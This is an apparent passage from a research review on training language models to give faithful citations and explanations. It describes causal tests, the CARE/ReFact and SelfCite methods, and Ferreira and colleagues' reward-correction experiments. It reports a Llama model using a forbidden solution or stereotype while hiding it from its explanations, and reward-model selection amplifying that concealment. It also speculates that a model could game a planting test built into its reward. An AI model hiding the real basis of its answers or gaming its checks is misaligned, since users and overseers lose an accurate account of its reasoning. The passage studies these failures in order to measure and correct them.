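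Jin and colleagues also gave the models passages that contradict well-known facts and measured how often the models answered from memory anyway. For the larger model, this rate fell from 20.8% to 13.1% on simple questions, from 22.3% to 18.2% on questions with several steps, and from 15.8% to 11.7% when several facts conflicted with memory. The larger model therefore relied more on the document, at least when the document contradicted what it had memorized.

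This still doesn't show that the restated facts determined the answer. The test also compares the complete training with no training, so it can't isolate the effect of answerability. CARE, an earlier method that trains models to bring evidence from the document into their reasoning, came within 1.5 percentage points of ReFact on all three sets. To test whether the restated facts determine the answer, an experimenter could change Deptford to another town in the reasoning, leave the document alone, and see whether the answer changes to match.

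### When a reward favours hiding the real basis

Training with a reward can also make explanations less faithful. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores responses by how well they fit human preferences. The reward model usually receives only the prompt and the response, so it can't check whether the explanation matches what influenced the answer.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, created two situations where this matters. In *Math Book*, the prompt contains the solution to the problem the model has to solve and an instruction not to use that solution. In *BiasQA*, the model chooses "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone with a stated profession, such as a toolmaker, and is instructed not to rely on stereotypes.

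An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not follow the instruction in *Math Book*. Its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the solution present, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the solution was only 1.6 points higher. The reward model scored correct answers highly unless the explanation mentioned looking at the solution, so the best way to score well was to use the solution without mentioning it.

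When the researchers sampled 16 responses and kept the one that a 27-billion-parameter reward model scored highest, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Choosing among 16 responses also raised accuracy when the solution was missing, so hidden copying doesn't account for the whole increase. The result is clearer on *BiasQA*, where the profession's effect on the rate of stereotyped answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, but admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

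To correct the reward, the researchers reran each prompt after replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used the forbidden information, and the reward model scored the response with that sentence included. They used the scores to choose the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt, and trained the Llama model to prefer the best.

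One version added the admission after any change of answer. The other added it only if the answer changed from the one the forbidden information pointed to. The table shows the share of explanations that were unfaithful. An explanation was unfaithful if it did not mention the forbidden information even though the answer matched that information only when it was present.

| Training | *Math Book* | *BiasQA* |
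|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Admission after any change | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Admission only if the change fits the forbidden information | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The correction worked well on *BiasQA* but made little difference on *Math Book*. The harm from ordinary training also depended on the reward model. With a smaller reward model, the rate on *BiasQA* after ordinary training was 13.2%, about the same as with no training, and the corrections lowered it to 8.0% and 7.4%.

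Some answers probably changed by chance. Before training, 24.8% of *Math Book* explanations counted as unfaithful, but the solution raised accuracy by only 18.1 points. The model must therefore have answered at least 6.7% of the problems correctly only when the solution was missing. Replacing the solution can change the model's answer for reasons unrelated to copying, so some of the admissions that training added were probably false.

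The correction also doesn't reward honesty itself. The program added the admission even when the explanation already contained one, so the training mainly discouraged the model from using the forbidden information. On *BiasQA*, the profession affected the answers less after corrected training than after ordinary training. That is good when the information is forbidden, but a model that cites a document is supposed to use it, so the reward would have to favour naming the influential text instead of avoiding it.

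### Which gains passed a causal test

A causal test changes or removes text and measures the effect on the answer. Only two of these studies tested the trained models in this way:

| Study | What the citation or explanation reward used | How the researchers tested the result | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Support | Other models and people judged support | None |
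| Chuang and colleagues | Necessity and sufficiency | GPT-4o judged support | None from the main test |
| Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy | Support | The training scorer judged support | None |
| Jin and colleagues | Marked evidence and sufficiency for GPT-4o | Marked evidence, and passages that contradict memory | For the document as a whole |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Preferences, with an admission after a changed answer | The same kind of change on new questions | For one known piece of information |

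Jin and colleagues' test with contradictory passages is the only causal test here that differs from the training reward, and it doesn't test individual citations. Ferreira and colleagues' test concerns a specific piece of text, but the researchers chose that text in advance, whereas a model citing a lease has to find the influential sentence among hundreds.

The planting test would be a good check on a model trained with SelfCite, because SelfCite's reward involves no planted words. If developers made the test part of the reward, as Khan and Bhuyan suggest, it would no longer be an independent check. A model could learn to ignore stray fragments at the end of a passage and still cite sources it hadn't used. Researchers would then need another causal test, such as changing a fact in the cited passage.
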